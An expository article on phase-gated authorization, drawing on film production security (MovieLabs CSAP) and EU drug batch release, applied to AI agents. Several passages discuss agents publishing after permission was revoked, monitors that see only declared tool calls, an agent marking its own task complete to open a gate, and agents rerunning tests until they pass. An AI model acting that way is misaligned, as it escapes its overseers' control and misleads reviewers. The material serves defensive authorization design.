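# Phase-Gated Authorization for AI Agents: Lessons from Film Production, Drug Batch Release and Software Release Trains

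## What it means for permission to depend on the phase of the work

In many kinds of production, what a person may do depends on how far along the work is. While a film shot is in animation, an animator may change the swing of a character's arm as often as the shot needs. Once the client has approved the shot, the animator may no longer make that change, even with the same job and login. The people who light the shot, score it or cut it into the film now rely on it staying as it is, and a late change can force them to redo their work.

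Under *phase-gated authorization*, whether an action is allowed, delayed or refused depends partly on the current phase of the work. Film and television studios, drug manufacturers and software projects all have rules of this kind, mostly written for people, and the same rules might also be used to control AI agents. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a web service. It can rewrite code, send email or delete records on its own, and banning such actions outright would make it much less useful. A phase gate instead gives the agent freedom early in the work, when mistakes are easy to undo, and restricts it later, when they are harder to undo.

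### The life of one shot

*Production Statuses*, a guide from the visual effects training organisation CAVE Academy, describes a small, concrete version of such a scheme. Artists keep unfinished files in a work-in-progress folder, and nothing in that folder passes to other departments. When a file is ready, the artist saves a numbered version and supervisors review it internally. If they decline it, it goes back a stage; otherwise it goes through technical checks and then to the client. Once both the studio and the client have approved the work, it gets the status "Published – Final" and the instruction "Lock this down."

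The same status can permit one action and forbid another. For example, if work has passed internal review but failed its technical checks, staff may send it to other departments but not to the client for review.

A *phase* is a declared stage of a production process during which a particular set of permissions applies. A shot that everyone feels is nearly done is still in animation until somebody records that it has moved on. A *gate* is a check that a process must pass before it enters its next phase, or that an item must pass before it goes out. The internal review and the client review are both gates. *Release* is the step that makes held work available to people outside the production process, as when a film opens or a software update reaches its users.

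An *approval* is an explicit yes from an authorized person to a specified action or item. A *freeze* is a phase that rules out changes unless someone grants an exception. An *exception* is a recorded permission to do something that the current phase otherwise forbids. For example, a director who spots a flaw in the arm after final approval needs an exception to have it changed.

The last element is the *enforcement point*, the component that allows or blocks an action regardless of what the actor intends. "Lock this down" is an instruction to staff, and an artist in a hurry can still edit the file unless software blocks the write. Autodesk's *Tracking statuses for client-side productions*, a help page for studio tracking software, describes software that does block access. Its statuses for a shot run from "Bid In Progress" to "Final Approved", and the default permissions give outside vendors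 no access to shots at the bidding stage. A studio can define its phases in great detail and still have no enforcement point, and on paper that arrangement looks much like an enforced one.

The last term needed for agents is *effect*, a change that an action makes outside the agent's own workspace, such as a deployed build, a sent email or a deleted record. *Cordon* (2026), a system that wraps an agent's tool calls in transactions, makes a similar distinction. It counts a local write or configuration change as a "mutation", which it can roll back while the transaction is open. But committing a message or a network request makes something visible outside, which may be impossible to undo.

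### Two decision functions

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate three terms that people often conflate. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether policy allows the requested action. Access control is the model and machinery that expresses and enforces the answer. The most familiar kind is role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles: animators may edit animation files, accountants may read invoices. A decision of this kind takes three inputs:

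f(actor, action, object)

A phase-gated decision takes two more:

f(actor, action, object, phase, version)

The version is included because an approval covers one exact version of an item, and a later edit voids that approval. In the made-up example below, an animator tries to save an edit to version 7 of a shot, and only the phase differs from row to row.

| Phase of the shot | Request | Role-based decision | Phase-gated decision |
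|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | Animator edits version 7 | Allow | Allow |
| Client review | Animator edits version 7 | Allow | Hold until the client has answered |
| Final | Animator edits version 7 | Allow | Refuse, unless there is an exception |

The role-based column must be the same in every row because role-based permission depends only on the actor, action and object, which do not change between rows.

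The middle row also includes deferral, which a yes-or-no check lacks. *Kairos* (2026), a security system that sits at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the computer, can release an effect, refuse it for good, or defer it until a later decision. A monitor that can only release or refuse has to decide when the agent proposes the effect, using whatever has happened up to then. Deferral lets the decision depend on something nobody knows yet, such as the client's answer.

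Phase-dependent permission arguably doesn't need a new function. Attribute-based access control already evaluates attributes of the subject, object, action and environment, and the phase could be one more attribute. A role-based system can also imitate phases if someone rewrites the roles whenever the phase changes. *CSAP Part 1* (2023), a security architecture from the film-industry technology group MovieLabs, treats access control as a property of an artifact, such as a file, and authorization as a property of the activity. But in a blog post on the same architecture, MovieLabs points out that a studio can authorize an assistant editor to work on new footage just by giving that editor another role.

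The objection is logically correct, but it leaves unresolved who keeps the roles or attributes up to date. A studio with thousands of shots in different phases would need thousands of small permission changes, each at the right moment, and a missed change leaves in place access that should have ended, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers took up this problem in the 1990s, using paperwork as their model. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, started from the signature on a form, which enables certain activities, makes the signer responsible for them and is good only for a limited time. They argued that conventional systems switch permissions on too early or too late and probably leave them on long after the task has ended, and that no administrator could prevent this by tracking every running workflow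 by hand. In their model, each signature becomes an "authorization-step" with its own set of permissions and five possible states: dormant, invoked, valid, hold and invalid. The permissions work only while the step is valid. Suspending the step switches them off without cancelling them, and each permission also has a usage count, so it can run out. TBAC extends the classical definition of a permission, an element of S × O × A (subjects, objects and actions), to an element of S × O × A × U × AS, where U stands for usage and validity counts and AS for authorization-steps. AS plays roughly the same role as "phase" in the function above, but on a smaller scale, since an authorization-step belongs to one signature in one task, while a phase such as client review applies to everyone who touches the shot. The paper presents a conceptual framework, and Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype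 when they published it.

### Permission, approval and the moment of effect

A phase gate has to separate permission to act, approval of a result, and the moment the result takes effect, which people often confuse. In the studio example, the animator has permission to edit the shot, but that doesn't mean the edit is good. A supervisor then approves version 7, but the approved file is still in the versions folder, and the other departments keep using what they had before. Their work changes only when someone copies the approved file into the published folder.

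With agents the same distinction needs finer words. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, define four of them:

- *Authority* is the whole scope of resources that someone may access and effects that they may produce.
- A *permission* is a unit of policy that represents one specific allowed operation or access.
- A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions.
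- An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

The running example is an assistant that prepares a report from a set of records and sends it to a named partner. The user has authority over many records and contacts, but grants the assistant authority over only those the report needs. Reading a record and sending it require separate permissions, so an agent allowed to read a record may still have no right to send it. Having a tool doesn't establish permission to use it either, so an agent with an email tool may still lack permission to send mail.

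In the survey, "approval" means permitting an operation, usually before it happens. In a film studio or drug plant, it more often means accepting a finished product. Someone who approves an operation in advance has not seen the result. Approving the finished product avoids that problem, but the approver may have no say over where it goes next.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is about the gap between an approval and its effect. Suppose an agent prepares a software deployment with a valid approval, and the owner withdraws the approval before the agent deploys. The software, its target and its specification are all unchanged, so a service that checks only whether the files are the same will complete the deployment even though it is no longer authorized. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the "commit boundary", the last point where the system can still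 withhold the effect.

He tested this with coding agents that fixed bugs, ran tests and then published the result, in runs where the owner revoked permission to publish to production. When the publishing service checked only the state of the resource, it applied all twelve revoked writes from three models. When it also checked current authority, it applied none. The code in the twelve writes passed its tests, so testing the code alone could not have revealed that the agents lacked permission.

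This also happens outside the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent then executed. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. Thirteen of the seventeen concern a single product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

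Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of withdrawing an approval depends on how far the operation has gone. Revoking access to a database blocks future reads but does not affect data the agent has already copied. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, only that service can stop it. Revocation also cannot recall a message that someone has received. The position of a gate therefore matters a great deal, because the same check made one step later may be too late to prevent anything.

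### An open question

There is no established research literature under the name "phase-gated authorization". The survey by Zhou and Zhang sorts the work on agent access control into four families (writing policies, identity and delegation, checks on actions, and control of information flow), none of which is based on production phases. The survey's closest idea is a suggestion for future work, in which an agent is first authorized for limited exploration, then finds a plan that fits within the permissions it was granted, and any expansion of those permissions is treated as a separate request. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the development of AI-specific permission frameworks "relatively nascent" and proposes studying which existing models people could adapt.

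There are good reasons to doubt that gates built for people and fixed processes will also work for agents. In conventional distributed systems, programmers fix in advance which component calls which, whereas an agent works out its next step as it goes, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) makes a related point about the permissions people grant when they install an app. Such permissions work only if someone knows beforehand what the app will need. With an agent, often no one does, and asking the user each time instead leads to permission fatigue.

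Task-based authorization has the same problem. The traditional design looks up each task in a predefined database, but agents come up with tasks that are not in it. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) adapt the approach to agents, with permissions that last only as long as the task. A language model writes a policy for each new task, scores the task's risk and estimates its own uncertainty, and the system sends the request to a human when either number is too high. In their example, isolating a compromised database scores 9.5 for risk against a threshold of 8, so a security analyst has to approve it. They illustrate the design with two scenarios and report no experiments. They also concede that a malicious agent could word its task description to obtain more access than it needs, a weakness that a fixed table of phases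 would not have.

A gate at the point of release offers some reason for optimism, because it does not need to predict how the work will be done. A client can judge a finished shot without knowing how many times the animator started over, and the same could be true of an agent's work. But the gate only helps if the agent has no way around it. *Kairos* makes this its central design choice. Monitors that watch an agent's tool calls see only the actions the agent declares, so *Kairos* isolates the agent and leaves it no other channel. Studios and factories have rarely had to design for an actor that might try every possible way out within a minute.

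## Film and television production: permissions issued by the workflow

Many companies work on one film, and many of the people who handle its files do not work for the studio that owns it. The traditional protection, a locked building with a closed network, fails once editors, effects artists and sound mixers share cloud servers from different places, because the network no longer has a clear boundary. MovieLabs, a non-profit research venture founded by the major Hollywood studios, designed the Common Security Architecture for Production (CSAP) for this situation. In CSAP, permissions come from the production schedule. Assigning an artist to a shot can create a permission to work on that shot for about as long as the job takes.

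### Deny by default, with two aims

CSAP follows the "zero trust" approach to computer security, in which connecting from the right network does not grant access. MovieLabs' *CSAP Part 4* (2023), the volume on automated workflows, starts from two rules. The system must authenticate all people, machines and software before they can join any workflow, and must authorize them before they can join a particular one. Anything without permission is denied by default, so ordinary CSAP rules only grant permission.

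This default changes which mistakes people notice. If a coordinator forgets to authorize an artist for a new shot, the artist can't open the files and will soon complain. Role-based systems tend to leave old access in place, and nobody complains about that. CSAP avoids this mistake only if its rules also expire on time.

MovieLabs intends the architecture to protect the production environment from intruders, leaks and ransomware, and to protect the integrity of the workflow. Workflow integrity means that the right participants carry out each activity on the right device, with the right software and at the right time.

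A breach of workflow integrity can occur without an attacker. In one of MovieLabs' examples, the production has chosen the program Baselight for color grading (adjusting the color of the footage), so grading in Resolve is a breach. In another, editors must stay on version 2021.3 of Avid Media Composer because version 2021.6 changed a default setting. An editor who upgrades anyway commits a breach, even though their identity is genuine and they are allowed to open the file.

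In the example closest to a phase gate, an editor is still cutting a scene. The scene's review can have its own authorization rule, which takes effect only when the editor has finished. Until then a reviewer can't open the scene, even though reviewing it is the reviewer's job. Similarly, an AI agent may be entitled to deploy a build in general but wrong to deploy it before the earlier work is finished.

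### Why requests come from workflow management

MovieLabs uses "workflow management" to mean whatever schedules the work, issues work orders and tracks progress. It might be one person with a scheduling tool or a fully automated system, and a large production will have several. Workflow management requests permissions because, as MovieLabs' *Announcing Security Interop Whitepaper* explains, it has the information on what is happening in the workflow and so on what needs authorizing. A security department would have to get that information from someone else for each shot.

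Roles still matter when the workflow issues permissions. MovieLabs gives the example of a visual effects company that assigns an artist to a shot for the next four days. The company can require both that the artist belongs to a group permitted to do that kind of work and that the schedule currently assigns the artist to this particular job.

The drawback is that this approach depends on the scheduling system being trustworthy. MovieLabs assumes it is, but concedes that a subverted one could start work that nobody should permit. The security services can check where a request came from, but they can detect that the work shouldn't happen only if the request breaks a studio-wide policy. MovieLabs rightly adds that existing systems have this weakness too. It is more serious with agents because people like to automate progress tracking, and an agent that could mark its own task complete would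 open the next gate for itself.

### From request to enforcement point

A request to the authorization service can contain six fields:

| Field | What it specifies | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | A person, group, organization or service | Yes |
| Action | What the participant will do, usually a task | Yes |
| Application | The software, by name and version | No |
| Infrastructure | The server, remote desktop or other equipment | No |
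| Timeframe | A period that starts and ends at set times or events | No |
| Asset | A file, database entry or group of them | No |

In practice, MovieLabs expects the asset field to appear whenever a task uses assets. It is more surprising that the timeframe is optional, since the rule uses it to account for the phase of the work. MovieLabs says an authorization should last only as long as the task needs, but a request without a timeframe is still valid. There is also no separate field for the version of an asset, although there is one for the version of the software. Unless each version of a shot has its own identifier, permission to deliver the shot covers whatever the file contains when it is delivered.

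MovieLabs illustrates the life of a rule with an artist who makes computer graphics (CG) in Maya, a 3D animation program. While setting up the workflow, staff write a template for jobs of this kind. It sets the action and the application in advance, and leaves the participant, the timeframe and the list of assets for the request to supply. When the schedule assigns the job, workflow management sends a request that fills in the blanks:

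| Field | Template | Request | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Blank, for a CG artist | One artist's identifier | That artist |
| Action | Modify | | Modify |
| Application | Maya | | Maya |
| Timeframe | Blank, for the task's duration | 4 days | 4 days |
| Asset | Blank, for a list of addresses | 5 addresses | Those 5 assets |

A simple authorization service only copies the values across. A more sophisticated one can also set limits on requests. One of MovieLabs' sample limits is a maximum duration of six days, which would allow the four-day request but not an eight-day one. The scheduler can then adapt to the production's needs, but only within limits that somebody set beforehand.

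The service checks the request against global security policies before it creates the rule. These policies can come from the studio, production management or a current security alert. In one example, an effects artist's request names a personal workstation, which the studio doesn't allow. In another, the security team suspects a break-in on the editors' virtual machines and bans those machines, which blocks an editor's request for ninety days of access. A single conflict stops the whole rule. This check reverses CSAP's usual default, because a request passes unless a policy prohibits part of it. MovieLabs wants the service to report conflicts to workflow management but not resolve them.

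Next, a distribution service sends the finished rule to the enforcement points that need it, which can be in the network, storage, devices or applications. One request may produce several rules, since Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds each manage security differently. Workflow management can send its requests well ahead of time so that the artist doesn't have to wait, although MovieLabs would prefer rules to reach the enforcement points just in time.

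A studio can also enforce a rule by encrypting each file with a separate key. The enforcement point fetches the key and decrypts the file for the authorized task. This is harder to get around than restricting access to a folder, because a copied file can't be opened without the key. Encryption does little, however, to stop misuse by a person or program that has already opened the file legitimately.

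CSAP is least developed on what happens after a refusal. An enforcement point can't distinguish an improper action from one that a coordinator forgot to authorize. It could send an error message back up the chain, but MovieLabs warns that a flood of these messages might bring the service down, and leaves the matter to whoever builds the system. This is probably tolerable with people, because a blocked artist will call someone. An agent might instead retry hundreds of times or look for another route to the same file.

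### The dailies workflow

Dailies are the footage from a day's shooting, prepared so that the director and the editors can look at it. MovieLabs uses them as its main worked example. First the production hires the crew, creates their accounts and chooses a security level. The crew then agree on how they will work and how files will move between departments, and staff write the rule templates. After that the workflow waits for footage, and each event permits the next activity:

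| Event | What the workflow then authorizes |
|---|---|
| Camera and sound files arrive from the set | Copying in the data and verifying it |
| Verification finishes | Synchronizing the sound and uploading the files to the cloud |
| Sound synchronization finishes | Color grading |
| Color grading finishes | The director's review |
| The director approves | Transcoding (converting the files to other formats) and delivery to editorial and for creative review |

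The cycle repeats until shooting ends. Most events in the table only show that a step is complete, but the director's approval is a judgment about the result. Until the director approves it, the graded footage is much like a batch of medicine in quarantine, in that it exists but nobody has authority to convert or deliver it.

The example also shows that CSAP has no separate response for "not yet". Transcoding stays blocked because workflow management has not requested a rule that permits it, and at the enforcement point this looks the same as a permanent ban. *Kairos* can defer an effect and release it later, whereas under CSAP someone has to start the transcoding again after approval. Restarting takes almost no effort in an automated workflow, but an agent that takes the refusal as final could give up on the task or try something worse.

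The table shows when permissions begin but not when they end. Suppose the director has approved the footage and the colorist then wants to brighten one shot. If the grading rule ends when grading finishes, the colorist can't make the change. If the rule runs for four days, the colorist can still alter the approved footage during that time, and the altered version could be released under the old approval. CSAP allows either arrangement, so the choice of timeframe determines whether approval prevents further changes.

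### How fine-grained the rules need to be

MovieLabs notes that the steps in its table of dailies rules are illustrative and that productions are unlikely to use authorization rules at every step. It publishes the whole architecture as voluntary guidance, and each member studio decides how much to adopt.

MovieLabs' *CSAP Part 3* (2023) is more specific about how much is necessary. It sorts rules by how long they last. A short-lived rule covers one task, a medium-lived rule covers one workflow, such as the making of dailies, and a long-lived rule covers the entire production or a phase of it, such as post-production. There are three security levels:

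- Level 100, meant for most productions that adopt CSAP, has to support only long-lived rules.
- Level 200 adds medium-lived rules in parts of the system. A television series might use it in editing and finishing for a season finale.
- Level 300, for the sensitive material of a major film, is the only one that must support rules for individual tasks, and even then only in parts of the system.

No one has to use a kind of rule just because it is supported. Levels exist mainly because tighter security tends to cost more.

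The minimum version of CSAP has phase-gated authorization, but the phases can be months long. A rule that covers all of post-production can keep people out of the edit once that phase is over, but it can't stop an editor from changing a scene that the director approved yesterday. The fine-grained control in the Maya and dailies examples is optional, and MovieLabs expects few productions to need it. Part of the burden is presumably setting up and maintaining so many rules. Software could do much of that work, so fine-grained control may be worthwhile more often for agents.

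### Publishing and caching approved shots

A studio can also protect approved work without taking away anyone's permission to edit. Blender Studio's *Pipeline proposal 2019*, which the studio now labels a legacy document, came out of a review of its film *Spring*. For about ten years, the studio had linked its characters directly into the shots that used them. Any change to a character appeared in all of those shots at once, which helped when the change was an improvement. But if a rigger, who builds the controls that animators use to move a character, saved a broken version, the animators had to stop until someone repaired or reverted it. A change to an asset could also make it impossible to re-render just part of a shot.

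The first of the proposal's two remedies is *publishing*. Artists already saved their changes to a version control system, which keeps a history of every file. Under the proposal, they would also publish results in a separate step, and these would be stored alongside the working files. An artist could save twenty times a day, but the next department would see only the published versions.

The other remedy is *caching* approved animation. Once a shot's animation is approved, the studio can save the movement to a separate file in a standard format such as Alembic or USD. Rendering then uses the recorded movement and no longer depends on the rig. The character's surfaces and hair can stay linked, so other artists can keep improving them.

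The proposal doesn't forbid the animator to keep editing after approval, but the edits don't reach the rendered film unless someone makes a new cache. This comes close to version binding, because the cache holds the movement as it was when the cache was made. The approach is attractive for an agent because the agent could keep experimenting in its own files while a single enforcement point controlled what it could publish.

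Relying on the publishing step has two problems. In Blender Studio's version, the artist decides when to publish, so publishing marks a boundary but is not a gate. An agent that can publish its own work is as free as before, with one extra step. Publishing also protects only people who use the published copy. It doesn't stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a record, because those actions never pass through the publishing step.

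### Evidence of real use

The closest thing to a public deployment report is MovieLabs' *Implementing Modern Identity for Production*, a case study of Riot Games, the game company behind the animated series *Arcane*. In early 2022 Riot began looking for a secure library of approved production material, and the technology company Sohonet built one. It holds 14,000 assets and has about 200 active users a month. Most users can browse watermarked copies but have to request downloads, which a security gatekeeper approves or denies. An asset's approval status also helps determine whether library viewers can see it.

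That is a working gate, and it depends on both the state of the material and the user's job. But the permissions come from roles that the IT department assigns, not from a production schedule. The case study doesn't name CSAP or describe requests, templates or rules with a timeframe. MovieLabs' *A New Approach to Security*, the overview page for the architecture, says only that Sohonet used MovieLabs' "security principles".

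The Riot project does support one practical argument for automating permissions. Without a central system, adding 100 people who each need five permissions would have meant hundreds of manual changes. Riot's IT team can now assign people to groups in the company directory, and the library then updates automatically. Removing someone from the directory ends their access. Roles would have been hard to manage by hand even though they change less often than the phase of a shot.

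Other signs of adoption are weaker:

- MovieLabs' *Announcing CSAP v1.2 Part 5* (2022) mentions "lessons learned from implementing it".
- Stephens, in *Securing media production with zero trust architecture*, calls CSAP "not just a theoretical construct". Stephens is in charge of production security at MovieLabs, and the article names no production that uses it.
- According to M+E Daily's *HITS 2024* (2024), MovieLabs and the Trusted Partner Network, which assesses the security of the industry's suppliers, were bringing CSAP into those assessments. This measures how prepared suppliers are, not what they run.
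- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a guide that matches CSAP's components to its own services, with the editing of dailies as the illustration.

There seems to be no public account of a film or series that ran the whole chain from scheduling request to enforcement point. One reason may be that CSAP's planned sixth part is unfinished. It is a common language for writing authorization requests, so that any scheduling tool could send requests to any authorization service. MovieLabs calls this language critical for making different systems work together, but its download page, *Production Security*, lists only five published parts and describes the language as work in progress.

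Even establishing who is making a request is difficult on an ordinary workstation, according to the *Annual Review for Zero Trust Working Group* (2025) from the Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which hosts open-source software for film-making. Desktop programs often rely on the computer's own login, which identifies the running process rather than the user and works badly for online services. Others use API keys (passwords for software), which last a long time and are hard to track or cancel. The group, led by MovieLabs, has designed a small local server that would log the user in once and then confirm their identity to each program. In October 2025, the group was still moving from early designs to formal requirements.

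Pennington (2026), in *MovieLabs builds on two decades of achievement in film and TV*, an article written for MovieLabs, calls production security perhaps the biggest hurdle in MovieLabs' plans for 2030. Eddie Drake, the technology chief of Disney's studio technology group, says that applying zero trust to legacy infrastructure "is tough" and that it is easier to start from scratch. MovieLabs' chief executive, Richard Berger, adds that productions avoid risk and usually add security after they have designed the workflow. Someone building a new system for agents has an advantage here because they have no legacy infrastructure to work around.

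### AI agents in production

CSAP already accommodates agents, at least on paper. It allows for approved participants "whether human or machine", and MovieLabs defines an application broadly enough to include software that runs autonomously. A studio could therefore treat an agent either as a participant, with its own identity and permissions, or as an application that an artist uses. In the Maya example, an agent treated as an application would work under the artist's name, and the record would not show which of them changed the five assets. If the agent were a participant, it would have a separate record, and the studio could set a shorter timeframe for it than for a person.

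CSAP lets a production delegate authorization to an outside vendor it trusts. The production's rule then names the vendor as the participant, and the vendor decides which of its people do the work. If the vendor gave the job to an agent, the production could not tell from its own rules.

In its July 2026 statement *Building Foundations for Trusted and Reliable AI in Media Creation Workflows*, MovieLabs lists security and identity as one of four areas of its AI work. It says that as agents become "active participants in production environments", it "will document recommended practices" for trusted interactions among people, systems and agents, covering authentication, authorization, identity, oversight and operational controls. Another area is provenance, which includes recording what people and AI each contributed to a work. The statement doesn't mention CSAP, phases or approval gates, and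 it gives no date for the practices.

MovieLabs set a precedent for such a document in April 2024, when it released recommended practices for zero trust (MovieLabs, *Announcing Zero Trust Recommended Practices*, 2024). Stephens counts 43 of them. No equivalent for agents appears to have been published since the July statement. Manepalli's *MovieLabs Announces the MovieLabs Creative Vocabulary* (2026), posted the same day as that statement, describes a shared set of terms for lenses, shot sizes and camera movements.

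## Drug batch release: finished goods held until a named person certifies them

Film studios can decide how much of CSAP to adopt, but drug manufacturers in the European Union may not sell a batch of medicine until a *Qualified Person* (QP) has certified it. The QP is an individual with legally defined training and duties, who certifies the batch at the end of production, when the tablets are already in their boxes.

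The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives the detailed guidance. It is part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the general rules for making medicines. A batch must comply with both GMP and its *marketing authorization*, the regulator's permission to sell that medicine, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test it.

### One batch, three steps

Take a made-up batch of paracetamol tablets. A plant in Ireland presses the tablets, a plant in Germany packs them, and a warehouse in Belgium will supply them to pharmacies. The release of the batch has three steps:

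1. *Checking*: staff check the manufacture and testing of the batch against defined release procedures.
2. *Certification*: a QP certifies that the finished batch complies with GMP and its marketing authorization.
3. *Transfer*: the batch moves into saleable stock or leaves for export.

Checking starts before the tablets reach Germany. Every EU manufacturing site must have its own QP, so the Irish QP signs a confirmation that the pressing complied with GMP and with the written agreement between the plants. After packing, a laboratory compares samples with the *specification*, the list of properties the product must have, such as the amount of active ingredient. The German QP may rely on the Irish confirmation instead of investigating the pressing again. Annex 16 lets the two QPs share responsibility, but whoever performs the final certification holds overall responsibility for the batch,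 according to *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a set of answers from the EU's medicines agency (EMA).

Certification produces a short document that gives the product's name, strength and pack size, the batch number, the destination countries and a statement of compliance, followed by the QP's name and signature and the date. The QP also records the certification in a register, which must remain available to the authorities for at least five years.

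The batch number ties the certificate to one set of boxes. If a trader later repackages the tablets for sale in another country, the authority there has to approve the repackaging and a QP has to certify the repackaged batch. This is a form of version binding, which is easier to enforce with tablets than with computer files because a file can be overwritten with a new version.

### Why certification doesn't put the batch on sale

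Certification is a judgment about the batch, while transfer makes it available to customers. In the example, the two steps happen in different countries. The sites must agree in writing how the QP will notify the warehouse, and the notification has to be "formal and unambiguous". The warehouse therefore shouldn't start selling after an informal phone call from Germany about good test results.

The gap between the steps also gives the manufacturer a last chance to stop the batch. EMA treats a certified batch as "placed on the market" once it is available for sale in a wholesaler's stock system, or once it reaches a facility where the manufacturer no longer controls when it becomes saleable. If the manufacturer supplies pharmacies directly, the batch is placed on the market at the first delivery.

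Suppose the German plant discovers a labeling mistake an hour after certification. If the manufacturer still controls the stock in Belgium, it can keep the boxes there. Once they are on the market, it has to notify the national authorities of any recall. Its options depend on who controls the boxes, not how far they have traveled. Santos-Grueiro's "commit boundary" for agents follows the same logic.

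Annex 16 covers how to notify the warehouse that the QP has certified a batch, but it has no procedure for withdrawing the certification before the transfer. An agent system based on this design would need one, because Santos-Grueiro's experiments involved that kind of late withdrawal.

### Quarantine

*Quarantine* is a status in which nobody may use or sell finished work until its release. An uncertified batch usually stays at the plant that made it, but the manufacturer can ship it under quarantine to another site that the authorities have approved for the purpose. The German plant could send its boxes to Belgium while the laboratory was still testing samples, so that the boxes were ready to sell soon after the QP signed.

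Radioactive medicines and some advanced therapies have such short shelf lives that EMA accepts shipment before certification. If the manufacturer needs to retrieve such a batch before certification, it can do so within its own quality system.

Quarantine needs safeguards against an early sale. The European Commission gives examples of two kinds:

- Physical safeguards include keeping the batch in a separate area and labeling it.
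- Electronic safeguards include validated computer systems, meaning systems that the company has tested and shown to work as intended. Such a system could refuse any order for uncertified stock.

The safeguards must stay in place when the batch moves between sites, but the manufacturer can choose which ones to use, and they vary in strength. A "quarantine" label is only an instruction, like "Lock this down" in the film studio. Software that blocks the order is an enforcement point, although it can't stop someone from physically moving the batch.

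Who can change a batch's status matters just as much. When a QP certifies batches remotely, EMA requires that only the QP have editing access to the certification function. It also rules out shared logins and requires technical proof that the QP is in the European Economic Area or Northern Ireland.

Someone could also tamper with a batch of imported medicine on the way, so the QP needs evidence that the shipment stayed secure. Test results from the factory are of little use if the boxes that arrive are different ones. *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, suggests printed seals, photographs, or numbered tags that staff record at both ends of the journey.

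### What the QP must do in person

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every manufacturer to have a qualified person (QP) at its disposal "permanently and continuously". Under the directive, a QP normally needs at least four years of university study in a field such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and two years of practical experience in testing medicines.

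The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU pharmaceutical law in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). The reform will replace the directive, and Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*, expects the new rules to apply from 2028. The reform keeps the role of Qualified Person (QP) but moves the conditions for becoming one to an annex. Those conditions offer no "real relief", according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, an industry news item.

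The QP has to do surprisingly little personally, given the training. Section 1.6 of Annex 16 requires the QP to make sure that the manufacturer's license permits the certification, that the certification meets any additional requirements of national law, and that it is recorded in the register. These three duties concern the authority to certify and the record of it, and none involves examining the product.

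Section 1.7 lists 21 further points. The QP is responsible for all of them but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside companies. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Number of points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and suppliers | 7 | Someone has audited the sites, and the supply chain is on record back to the starting materials |
| Sites and processes | 5 | The processes remain validated, and someone has evaluated the impact of any change |
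| Records and results | 4 | Records are complete, test data meet the specification, and investigations have gone far enough to support certification |
| Surrounding arrangements | 5 | Technical agreements and shipping arrangements are in place, and packs carry the required safety features |

Many of these points concern the organization that made the batch more than the batch itself. The European Commission accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's quality system, including its procedures, training, records and audits, but says the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded."

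Under Annex 16, QPs need detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility. If an outside company audits a supplier, the QP should ensure that somebody has assessed and approved the audit report in writing. When an audit could have a critical impact on quality, the QP should know the outcome before certifying the batches concerned. Audits also have to be repeated, since a supplier's reliability can change. EMA expects QPs who work remotely to spend time on site where applicable.

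Even so, a busy QP could sign any batch the quality system passes. The main deterrent is that the QP may later have to defend the signature.

Records can also mislead the person who relies on them by leaving something out. EMA warns that even a validated system is at risk if its user can repeat a test several times and report only the result they want. It calls this "testing into compliance" and wants reviewers to see failed and aborted tests as well. The warning applies at least as much to coding agents, which can rerun a test hundreds of times with little effort, so a reviewer who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the program is reliable or passed by luck.

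### When something has gone wrong

Annex 16 allows a narrow exception to the usual requirements. A QP may certify a batch despite an *unexpected deviation*, a departure from GMP or the marketing authorization in how the company made or tested the batch. MHRA's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016) contains a good example. The label on a medicine requires storage below 25°C, but on its way to the EU the batch reaches up to 29°C for three days. Before certifying it, the QP needs answers to four questions:

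- *Does the batch meet its registered specifications?* If the medicine itself fails one of its final tests, the exception is unavailable, no matter how small the failure.
- *Was the deviation unexpected?* It was if the company had designed the shipment to stay below 25°C. If nobody had tried to control the temperature, the company can't call the heat unexpected.
- *Has the company found and corrected the cause?* If it can't find the cause, the QP can't certify the batch under this exception.
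- *Is the impact on quality, safety and efficacy negligible?* Earlier tests found no problems after as long as three months at 30°C, so three days at 29°C should do no harm.

The company must keep a record of every batch that passes this way. MHRA notes that the company does not have to tell the authorities about a deviation that meets all the conditions. The record may therefore be an inspector's only way to learn about the deviation.

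The exception also doesn't cover batches made after the company learns of the problem. If it had already made three affected batches, the QP can consider all three, but the company has to make the next one correctly or apply to change the marketing authorization. EMA allows repeat use of the exception only while the company is fixing the problem and if the authorities have confirmed a need to avoid disrupting supply. Planned deviations never qualify. Without these limits, a company could make the exception its normal way of working.

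Regulators differ somewhat on which limits a batch must always meet. MHRA includes the limits for tests during production. EMA lets a QP accept a missed limit during production if a risk assessment confirms that it has no effect on the process or the product. But this exception doesn't apply to safety tests for biological medicines, such as the test for mycoplasma, a kind of bacteria. According to EMA's *Questions and answers for biological medicinal products*, a batch that fails one of these tests should be rejected.

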